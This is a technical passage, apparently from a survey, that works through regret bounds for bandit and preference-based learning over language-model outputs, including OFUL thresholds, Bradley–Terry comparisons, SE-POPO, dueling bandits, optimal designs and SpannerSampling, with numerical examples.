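The rate for K outputs does not help if K counts every text the model could write. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ outputs of 500 tokens, so log K is about 5,760. Ignoring constants and logarithms in T, √(dT log K) falls below T when T exceeds d log K, which is 23.6 million, more than d². The threshold is somewhat lower for shorter texts. For outputs of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log K is about 1,080 and the threshold is 4.4 million.

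If the language model proposes 16 candidates per prompt and the learner picks among them, log K is only 2.8 and the threshold drops to about 11,400. The threshold rises to about 134,000 with the factor of log T that the lower bound requires. With the cubed logarithm in SupLinUCB's bound and δ = 0.01, it rises to about 97 million, even if the hidden constant is 1.

The smaller threshold also comes with a weaker benchmark, because regret now compares the chosen output only with the best of the 16 candidates, not with the best of all possible outputs. The difference in reward between those two depends on how the language model draws the candidates.

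### When one output is clearly best

The d√T rate also covers problems in which the best output is only slightly better than the rest. If the best output always beats the next best by at least a gap Δ, regret eventually grows much more slowly. Each round's regret r is then either zero or at least Δ, so r is at most r²/Δ. Since r is also at most 2βw, the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of r². Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive a regret bound of order (log² T + d log T + d² log log T)/Δ.

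The gap-dependent bound does not lower the threshold for language models, because it still contains d². For d = 4,096 and a gap Δ of 0.1, d²/Δ is about 168 million before constants and logarithms. The gap is also likely to be tiny among all possible texts, since changing one comma in the best answer may barely affect its score.

For a fixed, finite set of outputs with a single best one, *The End of Optimism?* (2016) characterises the lowest regret that any consistently good algorithm can achieve as T grows without limit. This regret is proportional to log T, but achieving it may require testing outputs already known to be bad. Let the embeddings be (1, 0), (0.95, 0.1) and (0, 1), and suppose the learner has estimated the first coordinate of θ accurately but not the second. Comparing the first two outputs requires the second coordinate, and one test of (0, 1) gives as much information about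 that coordinate as 100 tests of (0.95, 0.1). An optimistic algorithm stops testing (0, 1) once that output's rating falls below the others', even if another test would be useful.

### Effective dimension

The number of coordinates enters the bound only because the derivation assumes the worst case, in which V grows equally in all d directions. Before that step, the bound depends on

γ = log(det V / det λI) = Σᵢ log(1 + μᵢ/λ),

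where μᵢ is the total squared length of the judged embeddings along the i-th principal direction (the i-th eigenvalue of their sum Σ φφᵀ). If μᵢ is far below λ, the direction adds almost nothing. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions with μᵢ above λ. OFUL's radius already uses det V, so the algorithm benefits without any change, and a developer can compute γ during a run.

The size of this reduction depends on how fast the spectrum decays, meaning how quickly μᵢ falls from one direction to the next. Two invented spectra illustrate this, both with d = 4,096 and the table's constants. In the first, each direction's share of the total is 2% smaller than the previous direction's, and the full bound becomes informative after about 120 million judgments instead of 15.5 billion. About 730 directions have μᵢ above 1 by then, so the embedding behaves like one with several hundred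 coordinates.

In the second spectrum, the i-th direction has a share proportional to 1/i². Six directions hold 90% of the total, compared with 114 in the first spectrum, but the remaining shares fall slowly and the threshold is still about 3 billion. After enough judgments, even a direction with a tiny share has μᵢ above λ. The share of variance in the leading directions, a common summary of an embedding, is therefore a poor guide to the number of judgments needed.

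The relevant spectrum is that of the outputs the learner chose. An optimistic algorithm favors outputs with large components in untested directions, so V may grow more evenly across directions than it would if outputs were sampled at random from the model.

A developer can instead reduce d by projecting the embedding to fewer coordinates. Reducing d from 4,096 to 512 cuts d² by a factor of 64, and reducing it to 256 cuts d² by a factor of 256. In the full formula, the thresholds fall by factors of about 89 and 400. But any part of the reward that depends on the discarded directions becomes an error in the linear model that collecting more judgments does not remove.

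*When Do We Need LLMs?* shows this trade-off in practice. The study runs LinUCB on text classification tasks, including banking complaints with 77 possible labels. The learner sees an embedding of the text, chooses a label and finds out only whether it was right. To vary the embedding size, the study uses Matryoshka embeddings, which are trained so that the first k coordinates can be used as a smaller embedding. LinUCB learns very fast with 2 to 16 coordinates but levels off at a low accuracy, while with up to 768 it needs more rounds and ends higher. Ordinary embeddings show the same pattern and do better than Matryoshka embeddings at medium sizes. The algorithm here keeps a separate linear model for each label, so with 77 labels and 768 coordinates it has 59,136 weights to learn. The trade-off would be different for a single weight vector shared by all outputs, so the experiment does not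 indicate which d would suit free text.

A learner also cannot try several embedding sizes and keep the best without adding much regret. In supervised learning, finding the right model complexity from data adds only a logarithmic overhead. Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), proves that the overhead is polynomial under bandit feedback. Testing whether a larger embedding is necessary may itself add regret.

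### Prompts and outputs with separate embeddings

The dimension can also be much larger than the embedding size. Suppose a retrieval model embeds the prompt as a vector q and the output as a vector a, each with 768 coordinates. If φ only lists the coordinates of both, the reward is a weighted sum over q plus a weighted sum over a. The part from q is the same for every output, so the same output would be best for every prompt. To reward an output for matching its prompt, φ needs the products of q's coordinates with a's, of which there are 768 × 768 = 589,824.

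Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2026), in *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing*, encounter this problem in recommender systems. Their learner receives a query and chooses one of M embedding models, which recommends an item. The learner then sees the reward for that item only. If the reward is exactly linear in the products and the learner knows how each model ranks items, the task reduces to a linear bandit with M actions and d = 589,824. The best available regret bound is of order √(dT log M log T). Dai and colleagues note that this bound is vacuous until T/(log M log T) exceeds 768², which takes about 21 million rounds with the eight models in their experiment. Each round would also take about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per model. They consider both figures unacceptable and give up on competing with the best choice for every query.

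They instead compare the learner with the best policy in a restricted class, where the probability of choosing each model depends on a quadratic function of the query. Their algorithm's regret is of order s√(MT), up to logarithmic factors, where s is the number of dimensions the embedding models use internally and can be far below 768. However, this result covers only a linearised substitute for regret, and an exact guarantee is still an open problem.

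As with the 16 candidates, the threshold falls because the benchmark is weaker, but here Dai and colleagues measured how much reward the weaker benchmark loses. On 97,345 shopping queries, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best quadratic policy loses an average of 0.011 per query compared with always choosing the best model for each query, while the best single model loses 0.035. A simpler class of policies, based on linear functions of the query, has a lower threshold than the full problem but loses 0.030, so it improves little on the best single model.

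A reward model doesn't need the product because the network processes the prompt and output together, so its last hidden state can represent how well they match. This keeps d at 4,096, provided the hidden state represents the kinds of match that judges care about.

### Loose bounds and actual performance

An upper bound on regret covers every problem that satisfies its assumptions, so it does not show that a given problem is hard. The lower bounds do not show this either, because they rely on rewards that depend slightly on every embedding direction and on outputs that vary in all of them. Human judgments may depend on far fewer directions, in which case the actual regret could be well below both bounds.

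The bound can far exceed the actual regret even in small problems. *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (Müller, 2025) tests LinUCB on a simulated task in which an agent picks one of six software tools for each query. The feature vector has six coordinates, made up of an embedding of the query, an embedding of the tool's description, a measure of their similarity and a constant. After 10,000 rounds, the cumulative regret is about 1. For this problem d√T is 600, and the full OFUL formula, with the same constants as before, gives about 22,000, which is more than the trivial bound of 20,000.

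The task was easy because the simulated reward depended on how well the query and tool matched, and one feature measured exactly that. A second version, which replaced the description and similarity features with a separate indicator for each tool, had nine coordinates and a regret above 1,000. Three extra coordinates cannot explain a thousandfold difference. The fit of the features mattered far more in this test, because the indicators cannot express a match between query and tool. Apart from the bonus, the algorithm therefore ranks the tools in the same order for every query.

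Müller's algorithm also explored much less than OFUL's guarantee requires. It fixed the bonus weight at 0.3, whereas OFUL's radius for six coordinates with R = 0.5 could reach about 4.7 by the last round.

This difference becomes extreme at d = 4,096. Suppose the judges have scored 10,000 outputs, spread evenly over all directions. With R = 0.5, the radius is about 37 and the width of an output of length 1 is about 0.54, so its bonus is about 20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one output's width is 6% greater than another's, the difference in their bonuses outweighs any difference in their true rewards. It takes nearly 40 million judgments for the bonus to fall below 1. OFUL with its prescribed radius would therefore choose outputs almost entirely for their novelty for a very long time. A developer can avoid this by tuning the weight down, as the Yahoo researchers did for LinUCB, but the proof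 of the regret bound no longer applies to the tuned algorithm.

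## Learning from comparisons between two outputs

The algorithms above learn from numerical scores, but most human feedback on language models is a choice between two outputs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the usual reason, which is that people compare two outputs more easily and reliably than they score one. If reward is linear, a learner can still estimate θ from such choices, but how much it learns from each choice depends heavily on which two outputs the judge sees.

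### From choices to logistic regression

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, converts rewards into choice probabilities. A judge who sees outputs y₁ and y₂ for prompt x prefers y₁ with probability

p = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Under the linear reward assumption, the difference is θ·z, where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), so p = σ(θ·z). This is a logistic regression on z. In the earlier example about the sky, answers D and B have z = (0.5, −0.1, 0), so θ·z is 0.28 and the judge picks D 57% of the time. If all the weights in θ were ten times as large, the judge would pick D 94% of the time.

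To estimate θ, the learner minimises

Σₛ log( 1 + exp(−cₛ θ·zₛ) ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where cₛ is 1 if the judge preferred the first output in round s and −1 otherwise. The design matrix becomes V = λI + Σₛ zₛzₛᵀ, so the learner tests a direction only when it shows the judge two outputs that differ in that direction.

Choices between two answers to the same prompt depend only on the difference in their rewards, so any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone cancels. Two answers with rewards of 5 and 4 produce the same choices as two answers with rewards of −4 and −5. This does no harm if the learner only has to pick the best answer to each prompt. But the comparisons don't show whether that answer is good or just the least bad, which matters for a system that should decline some questions or pass them to a person. Judges could reveal the missing part by comparing answers to different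 prompts. Even then, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics*, adding the same constant to every reward would not change any choice.

### Why lopsided comparisons carry little information

The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a parameter, is p(1 − p)zzᵀ for a single comparison. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the judge is equally likely to choose either output and shrinks quickly as the outcome becomes predictable.

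| Reward difference | Better output wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | about 40,500 |

With a difference of 6, the worse output wins only about once in 400 comparisons. Nearly every judgment would also favor the better output if the difference were 5 or 7.

Theorists summarise the worst case by a constant κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs the learner might show. If R_max is the range of the rewards, then

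κ = 2 + exp(R_max) + exp(−R_max).

The regret bounds include a factor equal to the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one output is chosen over the other. This factor is 5.1 when rewards span a range of 1, 405 for a range of 6 and about 22,000 for a range of 10. It appears because the proofs first bound the error in predicted choice probabilities, then convert it into an error in rewards by dividing by the slope of the logistic function σ, which is p(1 − p).

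Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential factor reflects a weakness of existing algorithms as well as their proofs. Several methods compare the current model's output with one from the original model, before any training on feedback. Suppose that two new outputs have rewards 6 and 5 higher than the original model's output. The new outputs win 99.75% and 99.33% of the time against the original, and the learner needs about 2,000 comparisons of each to separate those rates by two standard errors. If the judge compares the two new outputs directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

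### Replacing the opponent

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, removes the exponential factor by repeatedly replacing the opponent with a better one. It divides training into about R_max intervals. Within an interval, each comparison pairs an output from a fixed opponent policy with one from the policy being trained. The policy trained in one interval becomes the opponent in the next.

Within each interval, the algorithm controls a preference-based regret, which in each round is the probability that the best policy beats the opponent minus the probability that the learner's policy does. With d features, this regret grows as √(dT) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of a penalty for moving away from the original model. This growth rate does not depend on the range of the rewards. The algorithm explores using optimistic estimates of the probability of beating the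 opponent, whereas earlier algorithms used optimistic estimates of the reward itself.

Chen and colleagues then convert win probabilities back into rewards. If an output's reward exceeds the opponent's by no more than 1, it falls short of the best output's reward by at most 20·R_max times the gap between the two outputs' probabilities of beating the opponent. Early opponents are too weak for this bound to apply. But if the best output beats the opponent almost every time, a learner with small preference-based regret must also beat it well over half the time, so the learner's reward must be higher than the opponent's by some constant amount. After the opponent has improved by this amount about R_max times, it is good enough for the bound to apply.

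The final guarantee concerns the finished policy, not the total reward lost during training. To bring the policy's expected reward within ε of the best possible, SE-POPO needs a number of comparisons of order d·R_max⁷·log N/ε², where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The factor R_max⁷ improves on exp(R_max) only when the reward range is very large. At R_max = 6, R_max⁷ is about 280,000 and exp(R_max) is 403. The exponential does not overtake the polynomial until R_max is about 21.5, where the odds between the best and worst outputs are two billion to one, although hidden constants would move this point. The proof also assumes that the choice probability is linear in a feature vector for the pair. A linear reward does not imply this, because σ is nonlinear. Chen and colleagues also extend the result to more general function classes.

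Some experimental evidence supports using stronger opponents. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in rounds, with a reward model as the judge. One version compared two outputs from the current policy, and the other compared an output from the current policy with one from the original model. After the second round, the two versions beat the original model about equally often (87.0% and 86.8% of the time), but the first had an average reward of −3.35 and the second −4.09. The win rate against a weak opponent had almost stopped reflecting differences in quality.

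The gain from SE-POPO itself was small. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, the model trained with SE-POPO beat the original model 73.3% of the time after three rounds, compared with 73.0% for a rival exploration method and 72.4% for training without deliberate exploration. Chen and colleagues used a simplified objective that omits one term of the exploration bonus, because computing that term made training too slow.

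### Dueling bandits and the second output

During deployment a user may read both outputs, so both should be good. This situation can be modeled as a contextual dueling bandit, in which the learner receives a prompt, gives two outputs and observes only which one the judge prefers. Aadirupa Saha's 2021 paper *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* gives an algorithm with near-optimal regret for this problem. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, by Li and colleagues, adapts Saha's way of choosing the pair and defines regret as the best output's reward minus the average reward of the two outputs shown.

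Under their rule, the learner first keeps only the outputs that could still be the best, meaning those whose predicted advantage over every other output, plus an exploration bonus for that difference, is at least zero. It then shows the remaining pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. The uncertainty is the width √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the design matrix H weights each past comparison by its estimated p(1 − p).

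Suppose the estimate θ̂ is (1, 0), H is diag(9, 1), the bonus weight is 1, and there are four candidates.

| Output | Features | Predicted reward | Shortfall against P | Width of difference from P | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Q | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | yes |
| S | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.94 | yes |
| W | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | no |

The learner discards W because its prediction is too low even with the bonus added. It then shows P and S, the most uncertain pair. P and Q have the highest predictions, but they are so alike that a choice between them would give almost no information. As H grows, the first step keeps fewer outputs, and both outputs shown get closer to the best.

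Saha's regret bound is of order dκ√T, and Li and colleagues reduce it to d√(κT), up to logarithmic factors. With a reward range of 6, regret over T comparisons cannot exceed 6T. For d = 4,096, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Saha's bound falls below 6T after about 77 billion comparisons and Li and colleagues' bound after about 190 million. Li and colleagues doubt that √κ can be removed from the corresponding bound for training, because they measure the shortfall in reward instead of probability. SE-POPO avoids the √κ factor under different assumptions, by changing the opponent.

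The learner's task is much easier if regret depends on only one of the two outputs, because the learner can then make that output as good as possible and use the other purely for exploration.

### One-pass reward modeling

Logistic regression needs more memory and computing time than ridge regression. LinUCB computes its ridge estimate from two running totals, V and b, but no similar formula exists for the logistic estimate. An algorithm that computes the logistic estimate exactly must store every comparison and go through them all again after each new one, so its total computing time grows as T² log T.

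Li and colleagues avoid this by using each comparison once. The learner keeps only its current estimate of θ and the matrix H. When a new judgment arrives, it approximates the new comparison's loss by a quadratic, takes one step against the gradient, scaled by the inverse of the updated H, and moves the estimate back into the allowed set if the step took it outside. The amount of computation per step does not depend on how many judgments came before. This method also gives the better bound. H gives little weight to a comparison with a near-certain outcome, whereas the earlier analysis used V, which weights all comparisons equally, and allowed for the worst case with a full factor of κ.

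To test the method, Li and colleagues took φ from the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gives 4,096 coordinates. They used data from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with two responses and a label for the preferred one. With 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass method reached higher accuracy than a conventional fit by stochastic gradient descent, and the difference was largest below 10,000 comparisons.

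In a second experiment, each method could use only 6,400 comparisons. Some runs chose them at random, and others chose the most uncertain pairs. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaged over five runs.

| Fitting method | Selection | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refitting | random | 69.5% ± 0.5 | 4,876 s |
| Repeated refitting | most uncertain | 69.8% ± 0.4 | 4,982 s |
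| One pass | random | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 1,456 s |
| One pass | most uncertain | 70.4% ± 0.3 | 1,489 s |

The one-pass method is clearly faster than refitting, by a factor of more than three. The differences in accuracy are small relative to the spread between runs, and the one-pass method was slightly less accurate than refitting when pairs were selected at random. Choosing uncertain pairs raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the one-pass method and 0.3 for refitting. Li and colleagues also report that 6,400 selected comparisons did about as well as the 30,000 random ones.

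The program they ran differs from the algorithm they analysed. The matrix H would have 16.8 million entries at this dimension, so they didn't build it and instead approximated its effect with conjugate gradients, a method that needs only products of H with vectors.

They simulated deployment by processing the data in 20 successive chunks. Their rule for choosing pairs earned higher average rewards than showing two random responses, the two with the highest predicted rewards, or the ones with the highest and lowest. Pairing the highest with the lowest is a common way to build training pairs, but the outcomes of those comparisons are the most predictable.

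### Choosing comparisons for training

Before deployment, a poor output only wastes the judge's time. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, therefore select every pair before collecting the first judgment, by computing an optimal design over the feature differences z. This suits the way laboratories commission labels in large batches. The paper proves an upper bound on simple regret, which is the most reward lost on any prompt by choosing outputs with the final estimate, and shows that it matches a lower bound up to constants and logarithms. It assumes that θ and all embeddings have length at most 1, which limits reward differences to 2 and the exponential factor κ to 9.5.

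A design based on z alone ignores how predictable each choice is. Shen and colleagues include this by choosing the batch that maximises the determinant of

Σ p̂(1 − p̂) zzᵀ,

where p̂ is the current model's predicted probability. The rule favours pairs that differ in new directions and whose outcome is still open. A pair with a predicted difference of 6 counts about one-eightieth as much as a pair with the same z and a predicted difference of 1.

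Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules. They computed embeddings of prompts and responses with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, trained a small network with three hidden layers on these embeddings, and used its last hidden layer as φ. The data were two sets of prompts from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with 40,000 training prompts and ten responses to each. At each step they used a rule to select 125 to 1,000 comparisons from a pool of 20,000, labelled them with existing reward models, and retrained the network on all the data collected so far. They tested how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 responses to each new prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was.

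The weighted determinant rule, with or without credit for earlier batches, gave the best and most stable results across models and datasets. It beat the same determinant without the p̂(1 − p̂) weights, so accounting for how predictable each choice was helped. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped. Comparisons across different prompts made nearly all the rules more efficient, as expected if these comparisons reveal the part of the reward that depends on the prompt.

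These judges may have been unusually easy to model. A reward model scores every output on a single scale, so its judgments come from a reward function by construction, and it can compare answers to different questions as easily as answers to the same question. People may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good tax calculation. The embedding φ also changed at every retraining, so the theory, which assumes a fixed φ, motivates the rule but does not guarantee its results.

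Zhao and Jun object to optimal designs on different grounds. Designs of this kind reduce uncertainty about rewards everywhere, even for pairs whose order is already clear. If the confidence interval for a reward difference runs from 1 to 5, the learner knows which output is better, although the interval is wide. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.3, the learner does not know. Their greedy rule therefore queries the pair with the largest value of

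(half-width of the confidence interval) − |θ̂·z|,

which is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero.

The greedy rule can provably need far fewer comparisons than a rule that always queries the pair with the widest interval. Suppose d pairs each test a separate coordinate, and the reward difference is ε for one pair and 1 for the others. To order every pair correctly, the widest-interval rule needs about d/ε² comparisons, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

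The advantage depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun want the right order for every pair, and a reward model used for training needs to rank the other answers as well as the top one. But getting the last pair wrong adds only ε to regret. A learner that tolerates a loss of 0.1 could ignore that pair and make better use of the comparisons elsewhere.

### Cyclic preferences

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a reward function exists, but some patterns of choice rule this out. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but if a randomly chosen judge makes each comparison, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. To match these preferences, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If each pair is compared equally often, the best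 Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however much data the learner collects.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a model that allows such cycles. It replaces the vector θ with a matrix Θ:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( φ(x, y₁)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y₂) ), with Θᵀ = −Θ.

The condition on Θ, called skew-symmetry, ensures that swapping the outputs turns p into 1 − p. Two features are enough for the example. Let the embeddings of A, B and C be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120° apart, and let Θ have rows (0, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0). Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.67.

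The linear Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this model. It results when φ has a coordinate c that always equals 1, the entries of Θ that pair each other coordinate i with c are θᵢ, the transposed entries are −θᵢ, and all other entries are zero. The expression inside σ is then θ·φ(x, y₁) − θ·φ(x, y₂). But the general model has far more unknowns. A skew-symmetric matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free entries, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096, though Lee and colleagues assume that its rank is limited.

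When preferences form a cycle, no output is best, so the learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the example, this policy chooses A, B and C with probability one-third each. Regret measures how far the learner's policy falls below a 50% win rate against its strongest opponent, after adjusting for a penalty (the regulariser) that can keep policies close to a reference model. Regret counts only one of the two outputs in each comparison.

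Lee and colleagues' simplest algorithm uses this freedom. One output comes from the equilibrium policy for the current estimate of Θ, and the other from an exploration policy. The proof requires feature diversity: under the exploration policy, the average of φφᵀ must have all its eigenvalues at or above some C_min > 0, so that the outputs vary in every direction. Regret is then at most of order

min{ η d⁴ (log T)²/C_min, d² √(T/C_min) },

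where a larger η means a weaker penalty. This omits κ and, in the second expression, logarithms. Because of the penalty, regret eventually grows only as (log T)².

At language-model dimensions, the guarantees that rely on the diversity condition need a very large number of comparisons. Embeddings have length at most 1, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 1 and C_min cannot exceed 1/d. The √T bound is therefore informative only when T exceeds about d⁵, which is about 10¹⁸ comparisons for d = 4,096. Lee and colleagues give another algorithm that explores first, uses the low rank of Θ, and then commits to one policy. Its bound has no explicit power of d, but it contains powers of 1/C_min, and the theorem requires T to be at least of order d/C_min⁴, which is again at least d⁵.

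Real embeddings probably make matters worse, because the quickly decaying spectrum that helps OFUL makes C_min tiny. In the invented spectrum used earlier, with shares proportional to 1/i², the smallest of the 4,096 eigenvalues would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a flat spectrum. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling from several language models, or at several temperatures (settings that control the randomness of outputs), would provide enough diversity. That would vary the text, but the smallest eigenvalue depends on the embedding's least-used direction. Projecting the embedding to fewer coordinates would raise C_min, but would again risk a permanent error.

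## Choosing among outputs too many to list

OFUL's regret bound is the same for ten outputs as for 10⁴⁷⁰. In every round, however, the algorithm has to find the output with the highest sum of predicted score and exploration bonus. It can compute this sum for each of ten outputs but not for every possible text, and because φ comes from a neural network, no formula turns a promising embedding back into a text.

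The regret bound therefore covers only the number of judgments the learner needs, not the computation needed to choose which outputs to show the judge. An algorithm can need few judgments and still require too much computation to run. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this computation by the number of outputs the learner samples from a language model.

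### Sampling candidates

The simplest solution is to sample N candidates from the language model and compute the sum of estimated reward and bonus for each. The bonus adds little computation. With d = 4,096, computing φᵀV⁻¹φ takes about 17 million multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 trillion operations to generate 500 tokens.

OFUL's guarantee allows the set of available outputs to change every round, so it still holds for sampled candidates. But since regret then counts only the loss against the best candidate, the loss against the best possible text has two parts:

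(best text − best candidate) + (best candidate − chosen output).

Learning reduces only the second part. If the first part averages 0.05 per round, the learner loses at least 500 over 10,000 rounds, however well it predicts the judge.

The size of the first part depends on N and on the language model. If 1% of the model's outputs for a prompt are good, a set of 16 candidates contains a good one 15% of the time, and a set of 300 contains one 95% of the time. If only one output in a million is good, the learner needs about 3 million candidates to reach 95%.

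The average reward of the best 1% of the model's outputs is a suitable benchmark for this method, since a learner can match it with a few hundred samples. Zhu's dissertation uses smoothed benchmarks when the rewards of different actions have no known structure, because competing with the single best action is intractable in that case.

### Calling a maximization routine

Another approach assumes a routine that takes any vector θ and returns the output with the highest θ·φ(x, y). Recommender systems come close to having one, because they can store the embeddings of a fixed catalogue and search them quickly. Thompson sampling needs to call the routine only once per round, with the randomly drawn vector as θ.

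LinUCB and OFUL cannot use the routine directly, because the exploration bonus is not linear in φ. One remedy is to enclose the confidence ellipsoid in a polytope with 2d corners. For any output, the highest predicted reward over the polytope occurs at a corner, so the learner calls the routine once per corner and keeps the best result. Dani, Hayes and Kakade used this method in 2008. With d = 4,096, it takes 8,192 calls per round, and the larger region can multiply the bonus by up to √d, or 64.

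The learner can also use the routine to choose a small set of outputs for exploration. A barycentric spanner is a set of d outputs such that every other output's embedding is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, with A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 0.4), A and B form a spanner because C = 0.5A + 0.5B. If judges score each of the d outputs n times, no output has a squared width above d/n. An optimal design with the same number of judgments would lower this limit to 1/n, but a spanner is easier to find. The determinant of d embeddings is linear in each one, so the learner can use the routine to replace one output at a time with whichever makes the determinant largest. If weights between −2 and 2 are acceptable, this takes on the order of d² log₂ d calls to the routine, or about 200 million for d = 4,096.

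A chapter of Zhu's dissertation, based on 2022 work with Dylan Foster, John Langford and Paul Mineiro, develops spanner methods for contextual bandits. The algorithms have near-optimal regret, and neither their regret nor their running time depends on the number of actions. The experiments include real datasets with millions of actions.

Nobody has an efficient routine of this kind for free text. It would have to find the text that a reward model scores highest, which RLHF training tries to do approximately, using a lot of compute.

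### SpannerSampling and the base model

Foster and colleagues replace the maximization routine with sampling, which every language model can do. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, starts from a base model π₀ and penalises policies for moving away from it. The best policy under this penalty gives output y with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The analysis assumes that π* has this form with a reward linear in a frozen embedding, which implies that reward differences between answers to the same prompt are linear too. The learner knows the embedding only of outputs it has sampled.

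The running time depends on the coverage coefficient C, the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any output. Suppose that good answers have reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the base model gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts. With η = 10, π* gives a good answer 96% of the time and C is about 957, close to the number of samples it takes to see one good answer. A stronger penalty, with η = 5, makes the search easier by reducing C to 129, but π* then gives a good answer only 13% of the time.

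In the first of its two phases, SpannerSampling samples many pairs of outputs from the base model for each prompt and computes the width of each embedding difference. It requests scores only when the width exceeds a threshold, then moves to the next prompt. Each scored pair reduces the widths of similar pairs, so the number of scored pairs stays limited however many pairs the learner samples. Foster and colleagues set the threshold so that the predicted reward difference for any pair below it is wrong by at most about 1/η, which changes a weight exp(ηr) by at most a factor of e.

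In the second phase, the learner repeatedly fits θ to all the scores so far and samples one output from the base model and another from a policy that favours high predicted rewards. If the difference between the two outputs has a width above the threshold, the learner treats their predicted rewards as equal. This keeps poor reward estimates in untested directions from distorting the policy. To sample from the policy, the learner draws outputs from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, which takes about C draws. The finished model also needs about C draws per answer.

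To come within ε of the best penalised reward, with ε at most 1/η, SpannerSampling needs on the order of ηR_max²d²/ε judgments, up to logarithmic factors, where R_max is the range of the rewards. This number does not depend on C. The number of sampled outputs does, and is of order Cη²R_max² times the square of the number of judgments. With d = 4,096, R_max = 1, η = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1.7 billion judgments and 3 × 10²⁰ × C sampled outputs. The running time is polynomial but far too long to be practical, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better polynomial is possible.

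The factor C is unavoidable in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt and one hidden good output. The learner can either sample from the base model until the good output appears, which takes about C draws, or search for a vector θ whose policy favours that output, which takes time exponential in d. Their lower bound applies to every algorithm that requests judgments on fewer than an eighth of all outputs.

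A second hardness result concerns methods that explore by changing the training loss, so that the trained model itself produces novel outputs. XPO, a 2024 algorithm, does this by adding a bonus to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Foster and colleagues consider algorithms that show judges only outputs sampled from policies proportional to π₀ · exp(η θ·φ). They prove that no such algorithm can both run fast and use few judgments on every problem, assuming the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about computation.

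The proof encodes a logical formula in the embeddings. Unless θ represents an assignment that satisfies many of the formula's clauses, the policy almost always returns an output that carries no information about the reward, and finding such an assignment is intractable. SpannerSampling avoids this problem by filtering outputs after the base model has generated them. The hardness result is worst-case, and the embeddings of real language models may be much easier to search.

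Coverage can also be far better for single tokens than for whole texts. If π* at most doubles the probability of each token, it can still raise the probability of a 100-token text by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, which they describe as a proof of concept, whose running time depends on the token-level factor. The algorithm requires π* to have a linear form at every token, which does not follow from a linear reward for the whole text.

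### RepExp: selecting outputs for novelty

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) simplifies SpannerSampling into a practical algorithm called RepExp. RepExp averages a language model's last-layer hidden states over all the tokens of an output and projects the average to 512 coordinates with a sparse random matrix. From a large pool of outputs for one question, it picks the first at random, then repeatedly picks the output with the largest width given those already picked. Averaging over tokens was more than twice as efficient as using the state at the last or second-to-last token. Reward models usually feed the last token's state to their linear head, so the best embedding for measuring novelty may not be the best one for predicting reward.

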